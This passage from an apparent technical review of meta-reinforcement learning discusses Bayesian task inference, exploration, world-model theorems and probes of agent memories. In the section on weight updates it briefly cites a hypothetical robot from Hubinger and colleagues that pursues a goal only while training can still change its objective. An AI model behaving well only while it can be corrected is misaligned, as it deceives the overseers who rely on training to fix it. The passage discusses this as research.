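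Outer training again limited performance. A transformer with 265 million parameters, trained from scratch, did much worse than one with 23 million. The larger model did better than the smaller one only when it spent the first four billion steps of training imitating a trained 23-million-parameter agent.

On 1,000 held-out tasks, extra episodes raised the final-episode score in more than 80% of cases, with a particularly large gain from the second episode. The agent scored as well on single-episode trials as an agent trained only on those, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at them. The developers also had 100 people play 30 hand-made tasks. They improved at broadly the same rate as the agent, though they complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

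The memory can also hold experience that the agent did not produce. When another trained agent controlled the first episode, the Adaptive Agent did better in later episodes than it did without the demonstration, although it had never encountered such demonstrations in training.

The grid, maze and XLand experiments all ran agents for more episodes than they had met in training:

| Agent | Episodes per trial in training | Episodes in the test | Result beyond the training length |
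|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, small mazes | 2 | 5 | Paths grew from 39.1 steps to about 43, still below the 52.4 of the first episode |
| RL², as trained by Zintgraf and colleagues | 4 | 6 | Performance fell |
| variBAD | 4 | 6 | Performance held |
| Adaptive Agent | 1 to 6 | Up to 13 | Performance kept improving |

The Adaptive Agent's success may come from the varied length of its training trials, since an agent that always plays two episodes gets no practice with a third. Comparisons with other agents can't confirm this, because the agents also differ in size, memory and tasks. Tests within the Adaptive Agent's own system give a cleaner comparison. When trained on trials of one to six episodes, the agent stopped improving after the thirteenth episode. Training on trials of up to 24 episodes greatly raised its scores in later episodes, even with the original memory, and a memory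 four times as long raised them further. Lengthening the memory without lengthening the trials brought no gain. An agent apparently learns to use its memory only over stretches for which training has rewarded it.

The agent has access to the count of remaining episodes, but its first-episode scores hardly depended on it. The count may therefore have little effect on the agent's early exploration, although average scores could hide a change in how it explores.

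### Exploration without a reason to explore

More recent agents often use a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) report in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that transformers have become the more common choice in meta-reinforcement learning. Hoppmann and Scholz organise their 2026 survey around the developments that led to the Adaptive Agent. Rentschler and Roberts built their own agent on Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with three billion parameters. The agent reads a window of recent actions, observations and rewards as a sequence of tokens and estimates the value of each possible action.

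They asked when an agent that always picks the action it values most will still explore. They hypothesized that the task has to recur, the agent has to remember, and training has to credit actions for rewards in later episodes. They removed each condition in turn, on slot machines with three arms and on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that gives more reward the sooner the agent reaches it.

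The task changed with probability 1/n after every episode. The expected number of episodes remaining on a task was therefore the same however long it had lasted, so the agent could not learn to predict when the task would change. It could at most learn how many episodes a task lasted on average.

In the table, an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent that knows the task scores 1. The standard version has n = 30, a window of 1,024 tokens and a discount of 0.9 between episodes. Each of the remaining rows changes one of these settings.

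| Version | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| n = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| n = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| n = 1 (a new task every episode) | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Window of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Window of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| No credit for later episodes | Little change | 0.408 |

The standard agent also beat Thompson sampling on the slot machines, 0.704 to 0.614. Thompson sampling is a classical method that draws one guess about the arms at random, in proportion to how plausible it is, and then acts as if it were true.

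The first two conditions clearly matter for reward, but reward is an imprecise measure of exploration. When the task changes after every episode, knowledge from the last one is useless, so no amount of exploring would raise the reward. The agent's training data also came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so data collection was exploratory from the start. Only the finished agent's exploration emerged without an explicit incentive.

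Surprisingly, the agent in the third condition still did about as well on the slot machines, even with no credit for later episodes. Its choices varied a good deal between runs on identical arms and became more consistent as it gathered evidence. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to something like accidental Thompson sampling. They say the long, noisy history in the window makes the value estimates fluctuate while there is little evidence, so the agent tries different arms even though it doesn't value the information. On Frozen Lake, where getting information can take many steps, restoring the credit raised the score from 0.408 to 0.670.

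So an agent can explore usefully without learning that another episode is coming. The eleven-arm problem of Wang and colleagues is a stricter test. An agent using Thompson sampling would never pull the informative eleventh arm, because some other arm gives a higher reward under every possible guess about the task. Thompson sampling therefore can't explain why the trained agent pulls that arm first.

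## Why does training on many tasks teach an agent to infer which task it faces?

The agent that starts by pulling the eleventh arm acts as if it had worked out what the information is worth, although its trainer only drew tasks at random and adjusted the weights towards higher reward. This training can be enough, according to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), because drawing tasks at random produces experience that already follows Bayes' rule. A network that fits this experience well enough will therefore behave as if it applied the rule.

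### Bayes' rule in the training data

The argument is easiest to see with a network that only predicts. Suppose each pull of a slot-machine arm pays 1 or nothing. Before each trial, the trainer picks with equal probability between a good arm, which pays with probability 0.8, and a bad arm, which pays with probability 0.2. The network receives the result of each pull and estimates the probability that the next one will pay, but it is not told which arm the trainer picked.

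Of 100 trials, about 50 have the good arm, and 40 of those begin with a win. The other 50 have the bad arm, and 10 of those begin with a win. So 50 trials begin with a win, and the second pull also wins in 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 of these, or 68%. A network trained for accuracy has to learn to predict 0.68 after a win, and it can do so just by fitting frequencies. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because a win raises the probability of a good arm from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

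For the general case, let θ be the task (in earlier formulas it meant the weights), P(θ) the task sampler's probabilities, and x the sequence of observations in a trial. The network's strategy π assigns a probability to each sequence, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log\pi(x)]=-\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x)$$

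where P(x) = Σ P(θ)P(x|θ), summed over tasks. The second step works because the loss depends on the observations and not directly on θ, so we can sum the tasks out. What remains is the cross-entropy between P and π, which is lowest when π equals P. One step at a time, the best prediction is therefore

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

with

$$P(\theta\mid x_{\le t})\propto P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

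The posterior predictive distribution averages the next observation's distribution under each task θ, weighted by how probable that task is given the past. It is the correct distribution of the next observation for anyone who has seen the past but not θ. Bayes' rule gives the weights by updating from P(θ), so the ideal predictor's prior is the distribution from which the trainer samples tasks.

A coin-tossing example from Ortega and colleagues shows where that prior ends up. The trainer draws a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n tosses with h heads, the best estimate of the chance that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The memory needs to hold only the two counts, so heads followed by tails leaves it in the same state as tails followed by heads. A small recurrent network that they trained on this problem developed a memory with a very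 similar structure. The constants 1 and 2 reflect how the trainer draws coins. If the trainer favoured nearly fair coins, the best formula might be (h + 10)/(n + 20), which responds more slowly to evidence. These constants are the same in every trial, so a network trained this way would have to keep them, in some form, in its weights.

### From prediction to action

An agent's actions affect what it observes. The environment's responses to those actions are evidence about the task, but the actions themselves are not, because the agent chose them knowing only the history. Bayes' rule still applies, using the probability of each response given the action.

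It's harder to say what the agent should do with the resulting belief. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the state consists of the visible state s and a belief b, which gives a probability to each task. With k steps left and no discounting, the highest expected reward is

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\sum_{s',r}P(s',r\mid s,a,\theta)\,\big[r+V_{k-1}(s',b')\big]$$

where b′ is the belief after the agent has observed the next state s′ and the reward r. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to a more useful belief, and this is why the eleventh arm is worth pulling. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits the formalism to Duff's work of 2002 and connects it to recurrent agents like those of Duan and colleagues, which carry the hidden context implicitly in their memory.

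At the start of a trial, b is P(θ). An agent that earns the highest possible average reward over whole trials must therefore choose its first action as if it knew the sampler's probabilities.

### Two pulls of a risky arm

Suppose the agent can now choose between the arm from the earlier example, now called the risky arm, and a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5. The trainer draws the good kind of risky arm with probability q, and the agent gets two pulls per trial.

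| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first risky pull pays | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Expected reward from a second risky pull after a win | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Expected reward from a second risky pull after a loss | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Total from trying the risky arm first | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Total from starting with the safe arm | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At q = 0.5, the risky arm has an expected reward of 0.5 on the first pull. After a win, the agent stays with it for an expected 0.68, and after a loss, it switches to the safe arm for 0.5. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.09, compared with 1.0 for pulling the safe arm twice. Both arms have the same expected reward on the first pull, so the whole gain of 0.09 comes from using the first result to choose the second pull. At q = 0.2, the expected total from starting with the risky arm is only 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.82,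 so the agent should pull the safe arm both times.

For any q from 0.2 to 0.8, trying the risky arm first is worth 0.64 + 0.9q, which exceeds 1.00 when q is above 0.4. The agent takes its first action before it has any evidence about the current arm, so if the agent is optimal, an observer can infer from that action whether the sampler's q is above or below 0.4. The action can also reflect the episode structure. With only one pull, the threshold would be 0.5, so an agent that starts with the risky arm at q = 0.45 is acting as if a second pull were coming.

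But the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal much more than this. For every q between 0.4 and 0.8, the best policy is to try the risky arm, stay with it after a win and leave it after a loss. So agents trained at q = 0.5 and q = 0.7 could end up with identical weights. Neither needs to represent the value of q, or to remember anything beyond its last action and the result.

With a different training signal, the agent's behavior would reveal more about the sampler. After one win on the risky arm, a network trained to predict its outcomes would give another win a probability of 0.68 if q were 0.5, and 0.74 if q were 0.7. Ortega and colleagues also describe training an agent to imitate an expert who knows the task. In this example, the expert would pull the risky arm when that arm was the good kind and the safe arm otherwise, so an agent with no evidence yet would imitate the expert best by pulling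 the risky arm with probability q. This is Thompson sampling, and an observer could estimate q from how often the agent starts with the risky arm.

### When the theory stops applying

The derivation describes the function with the lowest average loss, or the policy with the highest average reward, but training may not find it. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that it does "very strong". Whether training succeeds depends on the network's memory, the optimisation method and the tasks. In the worst case, the number of histories that each need their own response grows exponentially with the length of the trial. On bandit problems with 50 arms, Duan and colleagues' agent fell short of the best policy, although its network had the capacity to do better.

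The loss also doesn't directly constrain what the agent does after histories that never occurred in training, including every history longer than a training trial. The RL² agent whose performance fell after its fourth episode was by then acting on such histories.

A further condition is that the true task must be one the sampler could have drawn. When it is, not knowing the task in advance costs little. Compared with a predictor that knows the true task θ* from the start, the ideal predictor's total extra loss is at most

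$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(\theta^*)}$$

bits, however long the trial lasts. If the arm is good and q = 0.5, this is 1 bit, and at q = 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits. At q = 0 the bound is infinite, and no run of wins would ever convince the agent that the arm is good.

Suppose instead that the arm pays with probability 0.6, while the sampler only drew 0.8 and 0.2. Each win multiplies the odds that the arm is the 0.8 one by 4, and each loss divides them by 4. Wins are more common, so after enough pulls the ideal agent becomes almost certain that the arm pays with probability 0.8. It would still be right to prefer this arm to a safe arm that pays 0.5, but if the safe arm paid 0.7, the same belief would make it choose the worse arm. The derivation doesn't cover how real networks generalise outside their training distribution, so they may do better or worse than this.

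### Meta-learning without episodes

In the setups described so far, a trainer draws separate tasks and resets the agent's memory between them. Ortega and colleagues argue that neither step is necessary. In what they call spontaneous meta-learning, a network learns from a single unbroken stream of observations, and the conditions for learning to infer a hidden task arise on their own.

Suppose the stream comes from a generator with a finite number of internal states z, and the network has a finite number of memory states m. Both follow fixed rules:

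$$x_t=h(z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=g(z_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=f(x_t,m_t)$$

Over an endless stream, a memory with finitely many states must return to at least one of them, m*, infinitely often. We can cut the stream each time the memory is in m*, so if that happens at steps 2, 4, 7 and 10, we get three segments. Each segment begins with the same memory, just as a trial does after a reset. The generator's state at the start of a segment is hidden from the network and influences everything that follows, so it serves as the task. A learning algorithm that adjusts f using a long enough stretch of the stream in effect trains on a batch of trials with different tasks.

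For example, a single arm might switch between good and bad every few hundred pulls without any signal. A predictor with a small memory will keep returning to the same few memory states, sometimes while the arm is good and sometimes while it is bad. It will predict better if it learns to infer from the last few pulls whether the arm is currently good or bad.

The argument assumes that f changes slowly enough for m* to keep roughly the same meaning across the stretch used for learning, and that the generator is in different states on different visits to m*. If the state were always the same, there would be only one task and nothing to infer. The segments are not independent draws, because the generator's state at the start of each segment follows from its state in the previous one. Ortega and colleagues give the argument for the case of prediction, where the network can't affect the stream.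 Like the main derivation, their argument leaves open whether the learning algorithm finds a good solution.

They raise the possibility as a safety concern, because developers who have not designed the tasks can't easily control what a network meta-learns. It also makes it harder to conclude from an agent's inferences that the agent has a model of its training. In the example of the switching arm, the prior is how often the arm is good. Nobody sampled any tasks, yet the network infers its "task" exactly as it would if a trainer had drawn one.

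### Does competence require a model?

The derivation shows that the best agent behaves as if it had a model of its tasks. A policy that uses only its last result can pass the same test on the risky arm, so passing it is weak evidence about what the agent contains. Several theorems instead assume that an agent is competent and show what someone could reconstruct from its choices.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment. The experimenter may fix any variable, shift it, or do either with some probability, and tells the agent which change was made. They prove that, for almost all such decision problems, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the outcome. When the agent's decision errors are small, the model's errors grow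 in proportion to them. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

This theorem can apply to the task sampler if we count the sampler's draw as one of the environment's variables. In the corridor where the sampler puts the goal on the left nine times in ten, suppose an experimenter announces that they will force the goal to the right in a proportion p of trials and let the sampler place it in the rest. TheChance that the goal is on the left becomes 0.9(1 − p). An agent that always chooses the likelier side first will switch from left to right at p = 4/9, and an observer can calculate the original 0.9 from that switching point.

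This result depends largely on the assumption, however, that the agent responds correctly to every announced change in the odds. Such an agent already meets the "prediction under change" grade, and training with fixed odds gives little reason to expect one. The theorem also covers only decisions that affect the outcome without first changing the environment. The choice of a first direction can be treated this way, but a whole trial can't, because the agent's early actions affect where it goes and what it learns. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, and that agents robust to fewer changes would yield a less complete model.

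Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the range of environments with a range of goals in one environment. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, and for every such goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. To find out the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the experimenter offers a goal with two options, which the agent must choose between with its first action. It can bet that at most k of its next attempts at this transition will succeed, or that more than k will. If the true probability is 0.8 and there are 10 attempts, an ideal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 7 and on "at most k" from k = 8. The switch reveals roughly where the probability lies. In general, if the true probability is u, the estimate is off by no more than

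$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{u(1-u)}{n-1}}$$

so agents that can handle longer goals give more accurate models. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the dynamics with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

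The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model but, as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The result therefore counts as evidence of information on the five-grade scale, and showing use would need separate evidence.

The theorem also assumes a fully observed environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the task is hidden, the environment isn't fully observed. If we add the task to the state, the agent also can't reach every state from every other, because nothing it does during a trial can turn a bad arm into a good one. We could make those states reachable by including the boundary between trials, where the sampler draws again. The probability q would then be one of the environment's transition probabilities, and a goal such as "meet the good arm at most four times in the next ten trials,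 or more than four times" could test it. But an agent trained on single trials gets no practice with such goals, because its actions earn no credit for what happens in later trials. Without that practice, the theorem covers the dynamics within a task but not the probability of being given that task.

### Hidden tasks and the distinctions that matter

Two later works remove some of these restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. In the result for hidden states, the agent's first action is a choice between bets, and all its knowledge shows in that choice. The agent can then do as well as possible by moving at random. This works because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being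 able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden dynamics.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines competence through predictions about future observations, and only requires the agent to do well on average. Its result on memory applies quite directly to the risky arm. Suppose the screen goes blank between pulls, so the agent sees the same thing after a win as after a loss, and it has to bet on whether the next pull will pay. At q = 0.5, the right bet succeeds 68% of the time in either case, while an agent whose memory treats the two histories alike succeeds only 50% of the time. An agent whose success rate is within about 26% of the best possible rate must therefore remember the two histories differently, at least some of the time. This supports the idea that good performance requires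 an agent to track evidence about its task.

It gives much less support to the idea that the agent must know the sampler. Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half, and Nayebi proves that they can't generally recover the probability itself, though bets against lotteries with many different known chances can. Before any evidence, a risky pull pays with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. If the trainer varied the safe arm's payment from trial to trial and showed it to the agent, an agent that chose well on single pulls across the whole range would have to act on a fairly accurate value for q. With the payment fixed at 0.5, the agent's value for q only has to be on the right side of a threshold.

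Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that average competence over a fixed distribution of tasks guarantees only a partial world model. Any policy can also contain only a limited amount of information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy with m possible actions in each of n states carries n log m bits of information about its environment. A deterministic first choice between the safe and risky arms can carry at most one bit about q, because there are only two actions.

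### The update rule drops out

None of these results gives an agent a reason to model its weight updates. In the derivation from Ortega and colleagues, the best strategy depends on the sampler, the tasks and the loss, but not on the algorithm that finds it, so gradient descent and evolutionary search would produce the same predictions if both reached the minimum. Where several policies are equally good, or training stops short, the algorithm may affect which policy the agent learns. An observer might then find traces of the algorithm in the weights, but they wouldn't help the agent earn reward within a trial.

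The world-model theorems leave out the update rule for a related reason. Richens and Everitt's model contains only the causes of a trial's outcome, and the update happens after that outcome is settled. Richens and colleagues study a fixed policy in an environment with fixed dynamics. Such a theorem could cover weight updates only if the agent had goals whose success depends on how its own weights change. The robot that Hubinger and colleagues imagine, which goes to corner A only while updates can still change its objective, has such a goal.

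## What do the agents' memories actually represent?

An agent that earns the highest possible reward must act as if it held the right beliefs about its task, but many different memories could produce that behaviour. To study what an RL² agent carries from one episode to the next, Alver and Precup trained a control agent for comparison. They wiped its memory after every episode and, from the second episode onwards, included the task's identity in its observations. This agent always knew the task in later episodes but could carry nothing else forward. They reasoned that if an ordinary RL² agent ended up behaving the same way, its memory must be acting as a belief about the task.

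They compared the two agents in two environments. One was a two-armed slot machine in which one arm always pays 1 and the other never pays. A trial was ten pulls, each counted as an episode. Both agents averaged 9.5, the best possible score for an agent that has to guess on its first pull. The other was the corridor, with two episodes per trial, where both agents averaged 15.5 steps to the goal.

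With only two tasks, the match shows very little about what is in the memory. RL² receives its last action and last reward as inputs, so on the slot machine it could repeat an arm that has just paid and switch away from one that hasn't. This rule also scores 9.5 and needs no memory. A similar rule works in the corridor, where the agent could keep walking in the same direction and turn round only at an end that gives no reward. If the last action is still an input after the reset, this rule will take the agent straight to the goal in the second episode.

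The experiments show that one bit of information survives the reset, but not how it survives or whether the agent treats it as a probability. An agent that tracks uncertainty should also be able to hold an intermediate belief, such as 70%, but neither environment requires one. Comparison with the control agent can't test for this. In a task where evidence builds up slowly, an agent told the answer after one episode would have a large advantage over any agent that had to infer it. Alver and Precup acknowledge that their environments are simple and say that informative experiments require simplicity.

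### The simulation test

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used problems in which evidence builds up more gradually. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, such as coin tosses and draws from a normal distribution, and on four slot-machine tasks with two arms, all with trials of 20 steps. They chose tasks whose optimal strategy they could calculate exactly, and trained ten networks on each. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agent's.

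To compare the memories as well, they adapted the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Once its weights are frozen, an agent is a machine with two rules: one updates its memory after each input, and the other produces an output. One machine simulates another if we can translate every memory state of the other machine into one of its own, so that the translated states follow one another correctly and give the same outputs. In practice the test goes like this:

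1. Feed the same inputs to the network and the optimal agent. For slot machines, the trained network plays and the optimal agent receives the record of its pulls and rewards.
2. Reduce the network's memory, which has 64 or 512 numbers, to the two to four directions in which it varies most. This matches the size of the optimal agent's memory, and it kept between 88% and 97% of the variation in the trained networks.
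3. Train a small separate network, the translator, to turn the trained network's memory state into the optimal agent's state at the same step. Its average squared error on new trials is the state dissimilarity.
4. Put the translated state into the optimal agent and let it produce an output. The difference from the network's own output is the output dissimilarity.
5. Do the same in reverse, translating the optimal agent's states into the network's.

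If all four numbers are close to zero, the two machines are computationally equivalent.

Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked very well on both measures. The reverse translation was less successful, and the network's outputs were sometimes noticeably wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. An optimal coin predictor stores only the counts, but a network may be in different states after the same tosses in a different order, and a translator can't recover those different states from the same counts. Nothing in the training rewards the network for discarding the order. The translation procedure may also add some error, because it sets everything outside the network's main directions to an average value.

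State dissimilarity alone would have been misleading because it was often just as low before training. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map every history to a different point in its memory, which is known as a reservoir effect. A flexible translator can then recover the counts from that point. The memory contains the information as a recording of the trial would, but the untrained network does nothing useful with it. Decoding a belief from an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to form one.

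### Good behaviour with an untidy memory

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the same test to a wider range of problems. They compared RL² with an agent much like variBAD, whose memory is trained only to predict the next observation and reward. Both agents had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers. In the predictive agent, this narrow layer serves as the belief and is the policy's only input.

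One of the problems was Tiger, a classic test of acting under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the wrong door and 10 for finding the treasure. It can also listen for a clue, which gives a reward of −1 and is correct 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the version. In a harder variant, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step. The other problems were two-armed slot machines with fixed or changing odds, the eleven-arm problem, and a task in which a cart has to find a hidden goal.

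The table gives the state dissimilarities for the narrow layer, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. The first two columns of numbers show how accurately the translator could work out the optimal belief from the layer, and the last two show how accurately it could do the reverse.

| Problem | RL² to belief | Predictive agent to belief | Belief to RL² | Belief to predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
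| Two-armed slot machine, fixed odds | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Tiger, fixed, 80% clues | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, moving, 80% clues | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Eleven arms | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that RL² often acts almost optimally without learning a compact belief state. In both Tiger versions in the table, the translator could still recover the optimal belief from RL²'s layer at least as accurately as from the predictive agent's. But RL²'s layer also varied in ways that the belief didn't explain.

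This extra content seems to have little effect on the agent's behavior. When the experimenters replaced the layer's activity with a translation of the optimal belief, the difference in reward on the moving Tiger with 80% clues was about the same for RL² as for the predictive agent (2.01 and 1.99 on the same scale). The translation contains only the belief, so RL² must have been able to act well on that alone.

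RL² also acted poorly on two problems. When the tiger moved and clues were 70% accurate, only the predictive agent came close to the best possible return. On the eleven-arm problem, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but then used the information inconsistently. Wang and colleagues' agent solved its version of that problem, so the failure isn't a general limit of memory trained by reward. The two experiments used different networks and trial lengths and, according to Kuo and colleagues, gave the agents the information in different forms.

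The two simulation studies differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. Both tested two-armed slot machines with fixed odds, and both found that the network played near-optimally and that its memory held more than the optimal state. Mikulik and colleagues emphasised how well the optimal agent could simulate the network, and they reduced the memory to a few main directions before the comparison, which removed some of the surplus. Kuo and colleagues describe no such reduction, and they gave more weight to how poorly the belief predicted RL²'s memory. The choice of measure therefore accounts for most of the apparent disagreement. The cases where RL² acted poorly come from the harder tasks.

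The two agents' layers were the same size, so the training objective explains why the predictive agent's layer is more compact. Removing the penalty that keeps each new belief close to the previous one made the match worse on most problems, and much worse on the eleven-arm problem. Training the memory on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent improvement. Even in the predictive agent, only the narrow layer was compact. Its 256-unit recurrent layer was further from the optimal state than RL²'s on the two-armed slot machine (21.37 versus 11.43).

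A more compact memory isn't always better. In Tiger, the optimal belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, and it leaves out how many steps remain. An agent that also tracked time would know more about the structure of its trials, but its layer would score worse on this test. The test can't distinguish this extra knowledge from a useless record of the order of events.

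Kuo and colleagues suggest that better representations also help agents generalise. They trained both agents on the moving Tiger with clues that were 70% reliable and tested them with clues that were 80% reliable. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, close to the best possible, and RL²'s was −25.56. However, RL² had already fallen short with the 70% clues, so its poor result may have little to do with the change. The predictive agent may not have detected the change, because an agent that keeps treating clues as 70% reliable could still do fairly well when they are 80% reliable.

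An agent may not need the whole belief in the first place. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent controller only has to remember how the best achievable cost would change if the true state were slightly different. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, they show that the memory can be

$$h=P\hat{x}$$

where x̂ is the best estimate of the state and P weights each part of it by its effect on future cost. But training on reward alone didn't reliably produce this either. In a stabilisation task, most of the hidden states they examined contained no more about this quantity than a linear probe could read from the state of the environment itself. Nearly all of them did once the training included an explicit target for it. These were single control problems with no distribution of tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence about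 meta-reinforcement learning.

### Belief geometry in transformers

A transformer can look back at its inputs, which makes it even easier to find the necessary information somewhere inside it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does, so the history itself qualifies. The important question is whether the transformer computes a smaller belief state. To encourage this, the paper adds a training objective in which the transformer predicts its own next internal state.

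Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that ordinary training can be enough. Their transformers were not reinforcement learners. They only predicted the next symbol in sequences from a source with a few hidden states, whose rules the experimenters knew. In one such source, the symbols follow the pattern 0, 1, random bit, over and over. An observer who sees two 1s in a row knows that the second was the random bit and that a 0 comes next. In general, if η is the observer's list of probabilities for the hidden states, seeing symbol x changes it to

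$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing x while moving from one particular hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For a source with three hidden states, we can plot every belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. In the main experiment by Shai and colleagues, the possible beliefs about the source form an intricate fractal. They trained a transformer on the source's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the correct belief. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The match improved gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent everything to the centre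 of the triangle. These checks, and the choice of a linear map over a more flexible one, make a reservoir effect much less plausible.

The transformers also kept distinctions that they didn't need to predict the next symbol. In the source with the repeating pattern, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen 1 and then 0 both give the next symbol an even chance of being a 1, but only the second knows that it won't be the random bit. Shai and colleagues tested for such distinctions with another source, which produces two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Distances between the transformer's internal states matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activity of all the layers to see this, because the final layer alone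 didn't contain the full belief.

Later experiments extend the finding. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the attention mechanism first builds a different fractal by adding up contributions from past symbols, with less weight on older ones, and only the final layer matches the correct beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two sources influence each other, and a linear map recovers the correct belief about each almost perfectly (R² ≥ 0.992). *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the method to text that is closer to ordinary language and influenced by a hidden variable with eight values. The trained model's belief about that variable was a noisier version of the ideal observer's. Guessing the current value better than chance doesn't require a full belief, since one control model did so even though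 the map couldn't recover the correct belief from it.

These results come from fitting maps to activity, so they mainly show that the information is present in an accessible form. To show that the transformer uses it, researchers would have to intervene on the belief itself.

### Solving mazes without values or plans

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, intervened in a transformer while it was making decisions. The transformer had three layers and learned from examples of the best action. Its input was a record of another agent's exploration of an environment, followed by its own current location. The environments were 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes, and the locations in each new one looked unfamiliar. On unfamiliar grids, the trained transformer usually performed close to the best possible level even when the reward appeared only once in the record, far outperforming standard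 algorithms trained on the same record.

They then looked for signs of the two standard strategies in reinforcement learning. The first is model-free, where an agent learns how valuable each location or action is without predicting what will happen. They could decode such values in the grids, but the values fitted straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed to reach it. In the branching mazes, they could decode values only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't enough to guide the agent from further away.

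A model-based agent plans a route using a model of the environment, so it has to consult the steps between its location and the goal. Fang and Rajan blocked the transformer from looking up those steps when it chose an action, and it still chose correctly.

In the grids, the transformer seems to arrange its memories like a map, work out the direction from its location to the goal, and move that way. A linear probe could read both position and direction by the second layer. Blocking that layer's access to memories near the agent or the goal made the agent's decisions worse. The strategy also explains why the agent took shortcuts, often through locations missing from the record, in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

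A different strategy emerged in the branching mazes. The test maze has 127 locations, and moving towards the leaves is the right choice at only six of them, all on the path from the root to the reward. The transformer marks its memories of steps on this path while it processes the record. If its current location appears in a marked memory, it gets the correct turn from that memory. Otherwise, it moves back towards the root. Its decisions were unaffected when the experimenters let the last layer use only marked memories of the current location, but got worse when the layer could use only unmarked ones.

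So this transformer does much of its computation before it has information about where it will have to act, and stores the results alongside its memories. Wang and colleagues had seen signs of model-based planning in the behaviour of their recurrent agents, and Fang and Rajan think other settings might produce such planning. They analysed only the best of five training runs. The transformer also never had to choose what to explore, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would represent its uncertainty while exploring.

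### Knowledge of the task and of the sampler

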